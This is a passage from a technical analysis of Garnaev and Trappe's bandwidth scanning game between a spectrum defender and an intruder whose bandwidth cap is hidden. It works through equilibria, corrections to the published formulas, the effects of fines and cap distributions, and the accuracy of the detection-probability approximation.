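| 0.01 | 0.320 | 100% | 0.170 | scan 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 90% | 0.168 | scan 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.225 | 71% | 0.159 | scan 0.3 |
| 0.252 | 0.199 | 61% | 0.150 | any width |
| 0.30 | 0.175 | 52% | 0.140 | scan 0.01 |

Only at x = 0.252 is the scan width a best response to the use it induces. To find this width exactly, let m be the common amount. Attackers with caps below m use their caps and the others use m, so mean use is

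(0.3m − m²/2 − 0.00076)/0.261,

where 0.261 is the width of the range of caps. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives m² − 0.6m + 0.0798 = 0. One root is 0.401, which is more than any attacker's cap, so m is the other root, 0.199. The scan width follows from L(x) = m, which gives x = T − 2m = 0.252.

The 61% of attackers with caps below 0.199 use their full cap, which averages 0.119. The other 39% use 0.199 each, so the overall mean is 0.15. The defender detects an attacker with the smallest cap with probability 0.29, and an attacker that uses 0.199 with probability 0.45. The defender's expected payoff is about −0.087.

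The players might not find this equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose the defender starts by scanning 0.3 and each side then plays its best response to the other's last move. Mean use falls to 0.14, so the defender cuts the scan to 0.01. All attackers then use their full caps, mean use rises to 0.17, and the defender returns to 0.3, repeating the cycle forever. *Stationary Equilibrium Strategies for Bandwidth Scanning* (Garnaev and Trappe, 2013) reports similar behaviour in a game with repeated scans. If that game has a single equilibrium, successive best responses circle around it. If it has several, they settle on one after finitely many steps.

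The middle case covers only a narrow range of scanning costs. With the other numbers unchanged, the defender scans the maximum whenever C_S is below about 0.390 and the minimum whenever it is above about 0.420. An 8% rise in the unit cost of scanning can therefore cut the defender's scanning from 30% of the band to 1%. An operator with these payoffs would need a very accurate estimate of its costs to choose an intermediate width correctly.

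*Optimizing Scanning Strategies* (Garnaev, Trappe and Kung, 2013) solves the model for a known cap. With the present numbers, the defender in that solution scans 0.01 if the cap is below 0.15 and 0.3 if it is above. When the cap is hidden, the defender in this example scans an intermediate width, which it would not choose against any known cap except exactly 0.15. In the container game, by contrast, the defender's policy under uncertainty was almost always one it would also use against a known type.

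### Is the equilibrium unique?

Garnaev and Trappe state that the equilibrium is always unique, but they prove only that mean use does not rise with the scan width. If mean use equals R over a range of widths, every width in that range gives an equilibrium.

This can happen in the example. All attackers use their full caps at any scan width up to 0.05, so mean use stays at 0.1695. If C_S were 0.4195 instead of 0.4, R would also be 0.1695, and every scan width from 0.01 to 0.05 would be an equilibrium. Each attacker's use and the defender's payoff would be the same in all of these equilibria, but attackers would prefer narrower scans. Such ties occur only when R exactly equals the average cap or the minimum a, so the theorem needs only a small correction.

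Tao and Xu prove that the equilibrium is unique in games where each player's range of actions depends only on its own type, provided that a strict monotonicity condition holds. Under this condition, for any two different strategy pairs, the change in each player's marginal payoff times the change in that player's own action must add up to a negative total across the players. The bandwidth game fails this condition because the total is zero when the pairs differ only in scan width. The defender's net benefit from an extra unit of scanning does not depend on how much it already scans.

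The theorem also leaves out equilibria in which the defender randomises its scan width. The attacker's payoff is linear in the scan width x, so the attacker cares only about the average width. A defender that scans 0.3 with probability of about 0.83 and 0.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.252, induces the same use as one that always scans 0.252. At that level of use the defender is indifferent among all widths, so this is also an equilibrium. It would suit a defender that has only one wide scanner and one narrow one.

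The bandwidth game is easy to solve because the defender needs to know only the attackers' mean use, so the equilibrium can be found by adjusting x until Y(x) equals R. Games about where to inspect can be much harder. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can protect a fixed number of targets and an attacker with privately known preferences attacks one. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always find a Bayesian equilibrium of this game in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they have not proved that it always is.

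### What happens if attackers can stay out

Every attacker in the model must use at least a, so none can choose not to intrude. This restriction matters in the worked example, where every attacker would do better by not intruding and earning 0. In equilibrium, an attacker with the smallest cap earns −0.049, and even one whose cap does not bind earns −0.023.

Suppose attackers can stay out, doing no damage and paying no fine. At a scan width of 0.252, nobody would intrude, and the defender would be paying to scan an empty band. The defender would then scan less, and attackers would return, starting with those who have large caps. In equilibrium, the defender scans about 0.107 of the band. Attackers with caps below about 0.055, roughly 6% of the total, stay out, and the others use up to 0.271 each.

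Giving attackers the option to stay out reduces the scan width by more than half, but mean bandwidth use rises from 0.15 to about 0.165, counting those who stay out as zero. In the original model, scanning is worthwhile partly because the defender collects fines from small attackers who cannot avoid the risk. When some of them leave, the defender loses their fines, so scanning is worthwhile only if the remaining attackers use more bandwidth.

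The original equilibrium still holds for attackers who have another reason to be on the band. A fixed benefit of 0.05 from intruding, whether or not the defender detects it, would make every type willing to intrude without changing how much bandwidth each prefers. The model therefore suits a defender who is sure an intruder is present better than one who hopes to deter intrusion altogether.

### Attackers who do not need much bandwidth

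Garnaev and Trappe include two kinds of attacker. With probability q0, the attacker's reward grows with bandwidth, as before, and its cap comes from the prior q(c). A user who streams video is an example. With probability 1 − q0, the attacker wants only to be on the network, as a user who sends an occasional short message might, and receives a fixed reward if it escapes detection. This attacker uses the minimum bandwidth a, because more would only increase its costs and its risk.

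The defender still compares overall mean use with R, but overall mean use is now q0 × Y(x) + (1 − q0) × a. Equivalently, the defender can compare the mean use of bandwidth-seeking attackers with an adjusted threshold:

R(q0) = (R − (1 − q0) × a)/q0 = a + (R − a)/q0.

The equilibrium theorem holds with the threshold R replaced by R(q0), which rises as q0 falls, as long as R is above a. Attackers who use the minimum do little damage, so their presence reduces the benefit of scanning, and the bandwidth-seekers must use more bandwidth before a wide scan is worth doing.

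In the worked example, without the option to stay out, a small share of such attackers has a large effect.

| q0, probability that the reward depends on bandwidth | Adjusted threshold R(q0) | Scan width | Most that any attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.252 | 0.199 |
| 0.95 | 0.157 | 0.209 | 0.220 |
| 0.90 | 0.166 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| 0.85 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.300 |

If one attacker in ten needs only the minimum, the defender scans little more than half as much as before. The scan width falls smoothly to 0.05 as the share of these attackers approaches about 12%, then drops abruptly to the minimum of 0.01 and stays there. Above that share, all bandwidth-seekers use their full caps. Garnaev and colleagues found a similar jump with a known cap of 0.3 and a fine of 0.2, where the defender scans the minimum until q0 reaches roughly two thirds and then abruptly widens its scan.

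As long as the scan width lies between its limits, overall mean use stays at R (0.15 here), whatever the mix of attackers. When some attackers use only the minimum, the defender relaxes its scanning just enough for the others to make up the difference. The defender therefore gains little when more attackers use only the minimum, and its expected payoff rises only from −0.087 to −0.083 as q0 falls from 1 to 0.9.

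### Misprints in the published formulas

Anyone who applies the paper's formulas for a known cap should correct three errors. They do not affect the theorem for hidden caps.

One error is in equation 16 of the draft, which became equation D.2 in the journal version. The equation restates the attacker's best response in terms of the scan width x, but with two cases reversed. As printed, the attacker uses the minimum when x is below T − 2c and its full cap when x is above T − 2a, so it would use more bandwidth against a wider scan. The correct response is the full cap when x is at most T − 2c, the minimum when x is at least T − 2a, and L(x) in between. Garnaev, Trappe and Kung's earlier paper has the cases in the right order.

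The other two errors are in the table of equilibria for a known cap. Its caption gives the scan width for the middle case, but a factor a is missing from one term. The correct expression is

x = T − 2 × (C_S − F − (1 − q0) × V × a)/(q0 × V).

For the example's known cap of 0.3 and q0 = 0.8, this gives a scan width of 0.28. Without the factor a, the result would be 0.775, above the maximum of 0.3. The earlier paper includes the factor. The table's first row also lists the wrong detection probability for an attacker whose reward does not depend on bandwidth. The defender scans b and this attacker uses a, so the probability is a + b, not 2a.

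## How the distribution of caps changes the inspection level

In the bandwidth game, the prior over caps affects the defender only through mean use, which the defender compares with the threshold R. As long as the attacker's preferred amount L(x) is above the minimum a, mean use is the average of min(c, L(x)), where c is the attacker's cap.

The change in the average of min(c, L) at each scan width is enough to predict the effect of a new prior. If the average falls at every width, the width that used to keep mean use at R now keeps it at R or less, so the defender has no reason to scan more and usually scans less. If the average rises at every width, the defender scans at least as much as before.

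### Raising caps

Suppose some attackers buy better radios and no attacker's radio gets worse. The share of attackers with a cap above any given level then rises or stays the same. Economists call this a first-order stochastic dominance increase. *Distributional Comparative Statics* (Jensen, 2016) uses an equivalent definition, in which the average of every increasing function rises or stays the same. Since min(c, L) never falls as c rises, mean use cannot fall, so the defender scans at least as widely as before.

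When caps rise, the increase in scanning depends on which attackers' caps rise. In the worked example, the defender scans 0.252 of the band and no attacker uses more than 0.199. If every attacker with a cap below 0.1 upgrades to 0.1, the scan widens to 0.286. If every attacker with a cap above 0.199 upgrades to 0.3, the scan stays at 0.252, because those attackers were already using less than their caps. The defender therefore has no reason to scan more when only the best-equipped attackers gain resources. Lowering every cap by 0.01 cuts the scan from 0.252 to 0.211.

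### Spreading caps around the same mean

The prior can also become more dispersed while the average cap stays the same. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, define a mean-preserving spread as a shift of probability from the centre of a distribution to its tails that leaves the mean unchanged. They prove that repeated shifts like this amount to adding noise that averages zero at every starting value. For example, replacing a cap of 0.1695 with a coin toss between 0.039 and 0.3 is a mean-preserving spread.

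Spreading out the caps around the same average reduces mean use because an attacker with cap c uses min(c, L), which is concave in c. It rises one for one with c up to L and is flat after that. Suppose L is 0.2 and two attackers each have a cap of 0.2, so each uses 0.2. If one cap falls to 0.15 and the other rises to 0.25, the first attacker uses 0.05 less and the second still uses 0.2. Mean use falls to 0.175, although the average cap is the same.

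The next table applies this to four priors with a mean of 0.1695, each a spread of the one above it. The fine is 0.25 throughout, so R is 0.15.

| Prior over caps | Scan width | Mean use | Most that any attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1695 | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Uniform from 0.1 to 0.239 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.175 |
| Uniform from 0.039 to 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.150 | 0.199 |
| 0.039 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.261 |

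The narrow uniform prior reduces mean use, but not below R, so the defender still scans the maximum. Spreading the caps further reduces the scan, which falls to 0.121 at the most extreme spread the model allows, where every cap is either 0.01 or 0.3.

Spreading out the caps changes mean use and the scan width only if the spread crosses the preferred amount, 0.199. If every attacker with a cap below 0.199 instead had a cap of 0.119, the average for that group, neither would change.

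Unlike a spread, a higher variance with the same mean can lead the defender to scan more. Suppose three quarters of attackers have a cap of 0.13 and the rest have 0.29. The mean is 0.17, the standard deviation is 0.069, and the defender scans 0.23. Now suppose a fifth have a cap of 0.01 and the rest have 0.21. The mean is still 0.17, but the standard deviation rises to 0.08 and the defender scans 0.28. In the first population, much of the capacity belongs to attackers who do not use it all, while in the second, the attackers with the higher cap use nearly all of it.

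Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition of a spread applies directly to this game. Part of their proof uses the function max(y − X, 0), the amount by which a random quantity X falls short of a level y. An attacker's use is L minus the amount by which its cap falls short of L. By their condition, if two priors have the same mean, one is a spread of the other if and only if it gives the same or lower mean use at every L.

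Jensen also proves a general theorem about spreads in Bayesian games, but it does not cover this game because it requires each player to gain more from a higher action when the others choose higher actions. The defender meets this condition, since heavier use makes scanning more worthwhile, but the attacker does not, since a wider scan gives it a reason to use less. The theorem's conclusion would also be wrong here. Under certain concavity conditions on payoffs, the theorem predicts that a spread lowers every player's average action, but in the last two rows of the table only the scan width falls and mean use stays at R.

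### Does hiding the cap raise or lower inspection?

How hiding the cap affects the scan width depends on the benchmark. In one benchmark, the mean-cap benchmark, both players know that the cap equals the prior's average. Any uncertain prior is a mean-preserving spread of that known cap, so hiding the cap lowers the scan width or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the scan width falls from 0.30 to 0.252.

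Another basis for comparison is the public-cap benchmark, in which chance draws the cap from the same prior but both players learn it before acting. The defender then scans at a level of 0.30 against caps above 0.15, which make up 57% of the prior, and 0.01 against the rest, for an average of 0.177. Compared with this benchmark, hiding the cap raises inspection.

The second conclusion is not general. The following table varies the unit cost of scanning and keeps the fine at 0.25.

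| Scanning cost C_S | Cap known to equal the mean | Cap hidden | Average with public caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.199 |
| 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.177 |
| 0.424 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.150 |

When the cap is public, the defender can scan widely against strong attackers and barely at all against weak ones, so the average scan width changes gradually with the cost of scanning. When the cap is hidden, the defender must choose one width for all attackers. The defender then scans widely if the cost is below a threshold, even though many attackers are weak, and stops scanning if the cost is slightly above it, even though nearly half of attackers would justify scanning.

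### Why inspection jumps when the fine rises

A higher fine lowers R, because the defender collects the fine, and also lowers the amount that attackers prefer to use. With the other parameters of the example fixed, R = 0.4 − F and L(x) = (0.9 − F − x)/2.

At low fines, the defender scans the minimum and every attacker uses its full cap, so mean use equals the mean cap, 0.1695. The defender benefits from scanning more once R drops below 0.1695, which happens when the fine exceeds 0.2305. This threshold depends on the mean of the prior but not on its spread.

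What happens next depends on the highest cap. If all caps are known to be 0.1695, attackers keep using their full caps even against the widest scan, because L(0.3) is about 0.185 at this fine. Widening the scan does not reduce use, so nothing stops the defender from going from 0.01 straight to 0.30. With the uniform prior, attackers with caps near 0.3 start to hold back once the scan exceeds about 0.07. The scan width therefore jumps only to 0.07 and then climbs as the fine rises further, following

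x = 0.3 − F + 2√(0.522 × (F − 0.2305)).

The inspection level reaches its maximum of 0.30 at a fine of about 0.264. The climb is steepest at the start because very few attackers have caps close to 0.3, so the defender must widen the scan considerably before their restraint noticeably lowers the mean attack. If caps were spread uniformly from 0.1 to 0.239, the threshold would be the same, but the inspection level would initially jump to 0.19.

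| Fine F | Scan width, cap known to be 0.1695 | Scan width, uniform prior | Detection of cap 0.039, uniform prior | Detection of cap 0.3, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.230 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.231 | 0.30 | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.240 | 0.30 | 0.201 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.264 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
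| 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

At a fine of exactly 0.2305, R equals the average cap. This is one of the ties described earlier, so the equilibrium is not unique. Every scan width from 0.01 to about 0.07 is an equilibrium under the uniform prior, and every width from 0.01 to 0.30 is one if the cap is known to be 0.1695. In each case, the scan width jumps across the same range when the fine crosses this threshold. Garnaev and Trappe's uniqueness theorem for known caps needs the same exception as the one for hidden caps.

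Garnaev and colleagues plot these jumps for caps of 0.2 and 0.3 in the known-cap version. Their text gives the threshold fines as 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, but their formulas give 0.2 and 0.1. With a cap of 0.2, the scan jumps from 0.01 to 0.30 at a fine of 0.2. With a cap of 0.3, it jumps from 0.01 to 0.20 at a fine of 0.1, then rises steadily to 0.30 at a fine of 0.2.

### Why a higher fine does not replace inspection here

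In the standard inspection game, a higher penalty reduces inspection and leaves the violation rate alone. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, restate this result: if a crime earns g and the penalty is p, the inspector inspects with probability g/p, while the citizen's probability of offending depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. (Their own model, in which members of finite populations copy more successful peers, does allow high penalties to suppress crime.)

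Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, finds that the standard result holds even when both sides have incomplete information, so penalties still change police behaviour but not crime. The bandwidth game differs because the defender keeps the fine, so a higher fine also raises the defender's reward for detection.

We can separate these two effects by letting the amount the attacker pays differ from the amount the defender receives. We start from the equilibrium at a fine of 0.25, where the scan width is 0.252 and mean use is 0.15.

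- If only the attacker's payment rises, to 0.26, the scan narrows to 0.242 and mean use stays at 0.15, as in the standard game.
- If only the defender's receipt rises, to 0.26, the scan widens to 0.298 and mean use falls to 0.14.
- If both rise, the scan widens to 0.288 and mean use falls to 0.14.

The reward effect is several times larger than the penalty effect. A regulator whose fines go to the treasury should therefore expect its inspectors to do the opposite of what the published model predicts.

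Even the effect of the reward depends on the order of moves. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations when the inspector commits to a strategy before the other player acts. In the bandwidth game, where the players choose simultaneously, a larger reward reduces mean use.

### Why a higher fine can lower the detection rate

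For the attacker with the smallest cap, a higher fine raises the probability of detection until the defender reaches its maximum scan width, and then has no effect over the range in the table. For the attacker with the largest cap, the probability rises to 47% and then falls, reaching 40% at a fine of 0.4. Garnaev and Trappe's plots show the same rise and fall.

The explanation is that detection depends on both players' choices. An attacker whose cap does not bind uses (T − x)/2, so the defender detects it with probability

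x + (T − x)/2 = (T + x)/2.

A higher fine lowers T and, up to a point, raises x. In the hidden-cap example, x rises faster than T falls until the defender is scanning as widely as it can. Beyond that point, raising the fine by another 0.01 leaves the scan unchanged and makes the attacker use 0.005 less bandwidth, which lowers the attacker's probability of being detected by 0.005. Attackers with small caps don't cut back because they still want to use their full cap.

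When the cap is known to be 0.3, detection jumps from 31% to 50% at a fine of 0.1. It stays at 50% until the fine reaches 0.2, because the two effects cancel exactly in this range, and then declines to 40% at a fine of 0.4.

Garnaev and Trappe's formulas imply that detection cannot fall as q0 rises, where q0 is the probability that the attacker's reward depends on bandwidth, although they write that it can. T does not depend on q0, and the scan never narrows as q0 rises, so (T + x)/2 cannot fall.

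The higher fine reduces the expected damage even though the detection rate falls. When the fine rises from 0.264 to 0.4, an attacker with a cap of 0.3 cuts its use from 0.168 to 0.1 of the band. It escapes more often, but the expected damage it does falls by about a third, from 0.089 to 0.060. A defender who judged the fine by the share of strong intruders caught would wrongly conclude that it was too high.

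## Where the detection probability comes from and where it fails

The detection probability x + y in the bandwidth game comes from Garnaev and Trappe's first-stage game, whose exact solution is a step function.

### Placing two intervals on a band

The band has length 1. The defender places an interval of width x in it and the attacker places one of width y, without seeing each other's choice. The defender always detects the attacker if the intervals overlap or touch, and never otherwise. The defender maximises the probability of detection and the attacker minimises it, so this game is zero-sum.

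Suppose x = 0.25 and y = 0.2. The defender can scan either from 0.2 to 0.45 or from 0.65 to 0.9, with equal probability. These two scans leave gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. No gap is wider than the attack, so the attack touches at least one of the scans wherever it is placed, and the defender detects it with probability at least 1/2. The attacker can choose with equal probability between the two ends of the band, 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1. No single scan touches both, so the detection probability cannot exceed 1/2.

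The same reasoning solves the game for any widths. A set of N scan positions leaves no room for the attacker if the N scans and the N + 1 gaps around them, each no wider than y, can fill the band:

N × x + (N + 1) × y ≥ 1.

Let N be the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. A defender who chooses among N such positions with equal probability detects the attacker with probability at least 1/N. Since N − 1 positions are not enough, (N − 1) × x + N × y is less than 1, so N attack positions fit into the band with gaps wider than x between them. No scan touches two of these positions, so an attacker who picks one at random is detected with probability at most 1/N.

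Garnaev and Trappe call these strategies tilings and state the value in a different form. Let M be the integer part of 1/(x + y). The detection probability is 1/M if the leftover length, 1 − M(x + y), is at most y, and 1/(M + 1) otherwise. Their list of attack positions for the first case contains a misprint that makes the intervals slightly wider than y and the gaps exactly x, so one scan could touch two intervals. The k-th interval should run from k(x + y) − y − ε(M − k) to k(x + y) − ε(M − k), where ε is a small positive number.

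The payoff can also be the size of the overlap, as in a related problem of Ruckle's that Baston, Bostock and Ferguson (1989) solve in *The number hides game*. That rule would suit an inspector who seizes only the contraband they find, while the all-or-nothing rule suits one who needs a single trace to identify the intruder.

### How far the approximation is off

The exact probability equals x + y only when x + y is a unit fraction, such as 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. Otherwise, by the two inequalities for N, it lies between (x + y)/(1 + x) and (x + y)/(1 − y). If the widths x and y are both 0.05, the exact probability is within about 5% of x + y. If both are 0.3, the bounds are 23% below x + y and 43% above it.

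The next table uses the equilibrium scan width from the worked example, 0.252, with a fine of 0.25.

| Attacker's use y | x + y | Exact detection probability | Attacker's payoff at the exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.039 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.037 |
| 0.060 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.024 |
| 0.070 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.044 |
| 0.165 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.170 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.057 |
| 0.199 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.045 |
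| 0.300 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.005 |

The approximation overstates the risk to the smallest attacker and understates it for one that uses 0.199, the most any attacker uses in the original equilibrium.

### Why steps would unsettle the equilibrium

Between steps in the detection probability, using more bandwidth does not raise an attacker's risk, so the payoff rises until the next step and then drops. At a scan width of 0.252, the steps come at about 0.061 and 0.165. Every attacker with a cap above 0.165 does best by using just under 0.165. Attackers with caps between 0.061 and 0.107 do best by using just under 0.061, because the extra bandwidth available to them is too small to make up for the higher risk. About 69% of attackers bunch just below one of these two steps.

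Because of this bunching, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. At any scan width above the minimum, no attacker uses an amount just above a step, so the defender can save money by narrowing the scan slightly, which moves the steps up slightly without reducing detection. The minimum width of 0.01 fails too, because attackers with caps above 0.2425 bunch just below 0.2425, and widening the scan even slightly raises their detection probability from 1/4 to 1/3 at almost no cost.

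If bandwidth comes in fixed units, as radio channels do, the players have finitely many choices, so an equilibrium exists. However, the defender may have to randomise its scan width. The approximation x + y avoids this complication by smoothing out the steps.

### One tiling cannot suit every attacker

A more serious problem is that the defender's tiling depends on y. Both widths are known in the first-stage game, but the defender is unsure of y when the attacker's cap is hidden. Garnaev and Trappe still apply the first-stage detection probability to each attacker type separately, as if the defender could choose a different tiling for each one.

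Suppose the defender scans 0.25 of the band and the attacker is equally likely to use 0.2 or 0.05 of it. The exact first-stage detection probabilities are 1/2 for the wide attacker and 1/4 for the narrow one, an average of 0.375. The approximation gives 0.45 and 0.30, which have the same average.

The defender cannot achieve this average with any single strategy. To catch the wide attacker half the time, half of its scans must touch the left end of the band, from 0 to 0.2, and the other half must touch the right end, from 0.8 to 1. The right-hand scans start at 0.55 or later. If any left-hand scans started before 0.1, they would end before 0.35, and the wide attacker could use the gap between them and the right-hand scans. So no scan can start before 0.1, and a narrow attacker that uses the part of the band from 0 to 0.05 is never caught.

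| Defender's strategy | Detection of wide attacker | Detection of narrow attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling for the wide attacker | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Tiling for the narrow attacker | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best single strategy | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.3125 |
| Separate first-stage values | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |

The defender's best single strategy starts the scan at 0.05 or 0.70 with probability 1/4 each, and at 0.20, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.55 with probability 1/8 each. The attackers can prevent the defender from doing better. The wide attacker chooses each end of the band with probability 1/2. The narrow attacker chooses the centre, from 0.475 to 0.525, with probability 1/2, and the intervals that start at 0, 0.31, 0.64 and 0.95 with probability 1/8 each. Against these strategies, no scan succeeds with probability above 0.3125, so the separate first-stage values overstate detection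 by a fifth.

The error is always in this direction when the first-stage values are exact, because no strategy can do better against a type than the one designed for that type.

Making the cap public only partly solves the problem. If the defender expects a use of 0.2 and tiles for that width, an attacker that secretly uses slightly less fits inside a gap and escapes every time. The model instead assumes that the defender adjusts its tiling to the smaller width. A complete model would have both players choose width and position together.

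### When x + y is exact

The problem disappears if the space has no ends. Suppose a guard patrols for six consecutive hours in every 24, and an intruder needs two hours. If the guard picks its starting time uniformly around the clock, the patrol overlaps the intrusion with probability (6 + 2)/24, or 1/3, whatever time the intruder chooses. The intruder can hold the probability to 1/3 by picking its starting time uniformly too. The guard's strategy does not depend on how long the intruder needs, so the guard can use it without knowing the intruder's cap.

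Unlike the clock, a radio band has ends, but a scanner can treat them as joined if it can cover a piece at each end in the same scan. It then has probability x + y of catching any attacker that uses a single interval, and its operator doesn't need to know y. In the two-width example, this brings the average detection probability back to 0.375.

### What survives a different detection formula

The basic threshold logic does not require the detection probability to be x + y. An extra unit of scan width benefits the defender by

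(F + V × y) × (increase in detection probability) − C_S.

If the benefit of scanning more widely rises with the attacker's use, a defender that expects heavier use scans at least as widely as one that expects lighter use. The result that only mean use matters holds less generally, because it requires the increase in detection probability to be the same for every attacker.

The formula x + y − xy always lies within the bounds given earlier for the exact value. Under this formula, an extra unit of scan width raises the detection probability by 1 − y. With V = 1 and a fine of 0.25, the benefit of that extra unit is (0.25 + y)(1 − y) − C_S, which rises with y until y = 0.375, above every attacker's cap. The defender therefore still scans widely when attackers use enough bandwidth. Spreading the caps around the same mean also still weakens the case for scanning, and now does so even when every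 attacker uses its full cap, because the benefit is concave in y.

In the worked example, where C_S is 0.4, the new formula reduces the defender's scan from 0.252 of the band to 0.01, even though the two formulas differ by at most 0.05 at the old equilibrium. Under the new formula, every attacker in the example uses its full cap against any permitted scan, and the defender scans the maximum if C_S is below about 0.343 and the minimum if it is above. The model is therefore a better guide to how the defender should respond to stronger attackers than to the exact width it should scan.

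### Later models with fixed bands

In 2013, Garnaev and colleagues named a more accurate detection probability as a goal for future work, and Garnaev and Trappe did the same in 2014. Four of their later models avoid the approximation by dropping the choice of width. In these models, the spectrum consists of separate bands, and the scanner checks one while the intruder uses one. If they pick the same band, the scanner detects the intruder with a probability that depends on the band.

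In *Spectrum Scanning When the Intruder Might Have Knowledge About the Scanner's Capabilities*, Garnaev, Trappe and colleagues tried this approach on real radios. They divided 200 MHz of spectrum into ten bands and added artificial interference. The estimated detection probabilities ranged from 0.32 to 0.76. In one run, the scanner checked the intruder's band in the sixth time slot but missed the intruder, then detected it in the ninth. Overlap therefore does not guarantee detection, although the interval game assumes it does. If overlap reveals the intruder with the same probability d everywhere, the game's exact value falls from 1/N to d/N. Even at the highest estimate, d = 0.76, a detection probability of 0.50 becomes 0.38.

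If both players know the detection probabilities and care only about detection, each chooses a band with probability inversely proportional to the detection probability in that band. With two bands at 0.76 and 0.32, each player chooses the first about 30% of the time, and the scanner catches the intruder with probability 0.23.

The other three papers, all by Garnaev and Trappe, change what the players want or know. *A Stochastic Bandwidth Scanning Game* lets each player decide whether to pay for estimates of the detection probabilities. In *A Non-Zero Sum Bandwidth Scanning Game with a Sophisticated Adversary*, the intruder also values being unpredictable. In *A Fair Detection Strategy of an Adversary*, the scanner tries to spread detection more evenly across bands.

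Fixed bands remove the tiling problem because every intruder occupies exactly one band. They also remove the cap, so these models cannot be used to determine how wide to scan when attackers differ in how much bandwidth they can use.

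## Why the game can be solved as zero-sum, and what announcing the inspection level changes

The bandwidth game has the same equilibrium choices as a zero-sum game, even though its payoffs do not add up to zero because each player spends money that the other never receives. This equivalence makes the equilibrium easy to find and shows what the defender can gain by announcing its scan width in advance.

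### Paying the costs to the opponent

Suppose first that U = V, as in the worked example. An undetected attacker then earns what the defender loses, and the fine passes from one player to the other. Only the costs, C_I × y for the attacker and C_S × x for the defender, go to neither player. If each player paid its cost to the opponent instead, the payoffs would add up to zero. Neither player would behave differently, because each choice would still cost the player making it the same amount, and what that player received would depend only on the opponent's choice.

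If U and V differ, the attacker's payoff must first be multiplied by V/U, which does not change how the attacker ranks its options. The result is

V × y × (1 − x − y) − (V/U) × F × (x + y) − (V/U) × C_I × y.

The attacker cannot influence x, so we can drop the term −(V/U) × F × x and add (C_S − F) × x without affecting its choice. In the defender's payoff, we can replace F × y by (V/U) × (F + C_I) × y, because the defender cannot influence y. Both players then act as if the defender's payoff were

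W(x, y) = (F − C_S) × x + V × x × y − V × y × (1 − y) + (V/U) × (F + C_I) × y

and the attacker's payoff were −W.

With the worked example's numbers and a fine of 0.25, a scan of 0.1 against a use of 0.2 gives the defender a payoff of −0.105, while W is −0.085. Widening the scan to 0.2 raises both figures by 0.005, so the incentive to scan is the same under either.

Moulin and Vial (1978) named games of this kind "strategically zero-sum" in *Strategically zero-sum games*. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) restate Moulin and Vial's test for finite games in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. A game is strategically zero-sum if each player's payoff can be multiplied by a positive number so that the sum of the two splits into one part that depends only on the first player's choice and another that depends only on the second's. The bandwidth game has continuous choices, but it passes the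 same test with multipliers V/U for the attacker and 1 for the defender.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) uses a stricter definition that covers continuous choices but allows no rescaling. The bandwidth game meets it when U = V. One of the paper's examples is a contest in which players spend money to raise their chances of winning a prize. As in the bandwidth game, adding each player's spending to its rivals' payoffs doesn't change anyone's best choice.

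### One concave problem instead of two best responses

W is linear in x and convex in y, and each player chooses from a closed range, so a saddle point exists in which neither player randomises. When caps are private, each attacker chooses the y within its own cap that makes W as small as possible, and the defender maximises the average of W over the prior. The defender can therefore find its equilibrium scan width by maximising a single function:

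G(x) = the average over caps c of the lowest value of W(x, y) for y between a and c.

For any fixed attacker plan, the average of W is a straight line in x. G is the lowest of these lines at each x, so it is concave and any local peak is its global maximum. Its slope is V × (Y(x) − R), where Y(x) is mean use and R is the threshold above which scanning is worthwhile. Setting the slope to zero gives Y(x) = R, the condition in Garnaev and Trappe's theorem. In the worked example, G peaks at a scan width of 0.252, where it equals −0.0722.

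The shape of G also suggests how an operator could reach the equilibrium without calculating it. An operator that widens the scan slightly when mean use is above R, and narrows it slightly when mean use is below R, climbs towards the peak of G instead of cycling between extremes. This works if attackers adapt to each width before the operator changes it again.

When U = V, the zero-sum structure does not depend on the detection formula, because all money except the two costs passes between the players. This also holds for the complete model that the x + y approximation avoids, in which each player chooses the width and position of an interval jointly. If bandwidth comes in whole channels, that model has finitely many choices, and a linear program like the one for the container game finds its Bayesian equilibrium. The program may be large, but it needs no approximation and does not assume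 a separate tiling for each cap.

When U and V differ, whether the rescaling works depends on the detection formula. It works for x + y because the players' choices interact only through the product x × y, but it fails for x + y − xy, where no choice of multipliers passes the test.

### What the defender gains by moving first

In the commitment solution, also called the Stackelberg solution, the defender fixes its strategy and the attacker observes it before acting. The attacker sees the strategy but not the outcome of any randomisation. In the bandwidth game, the attacker learns how wide the scan is but not where in the band it will fall. If the attacker has several equally good responses, the usual convention is that it picks the one the defender prefers. The defender can normally induce this choice by changing its strategy very slightly.

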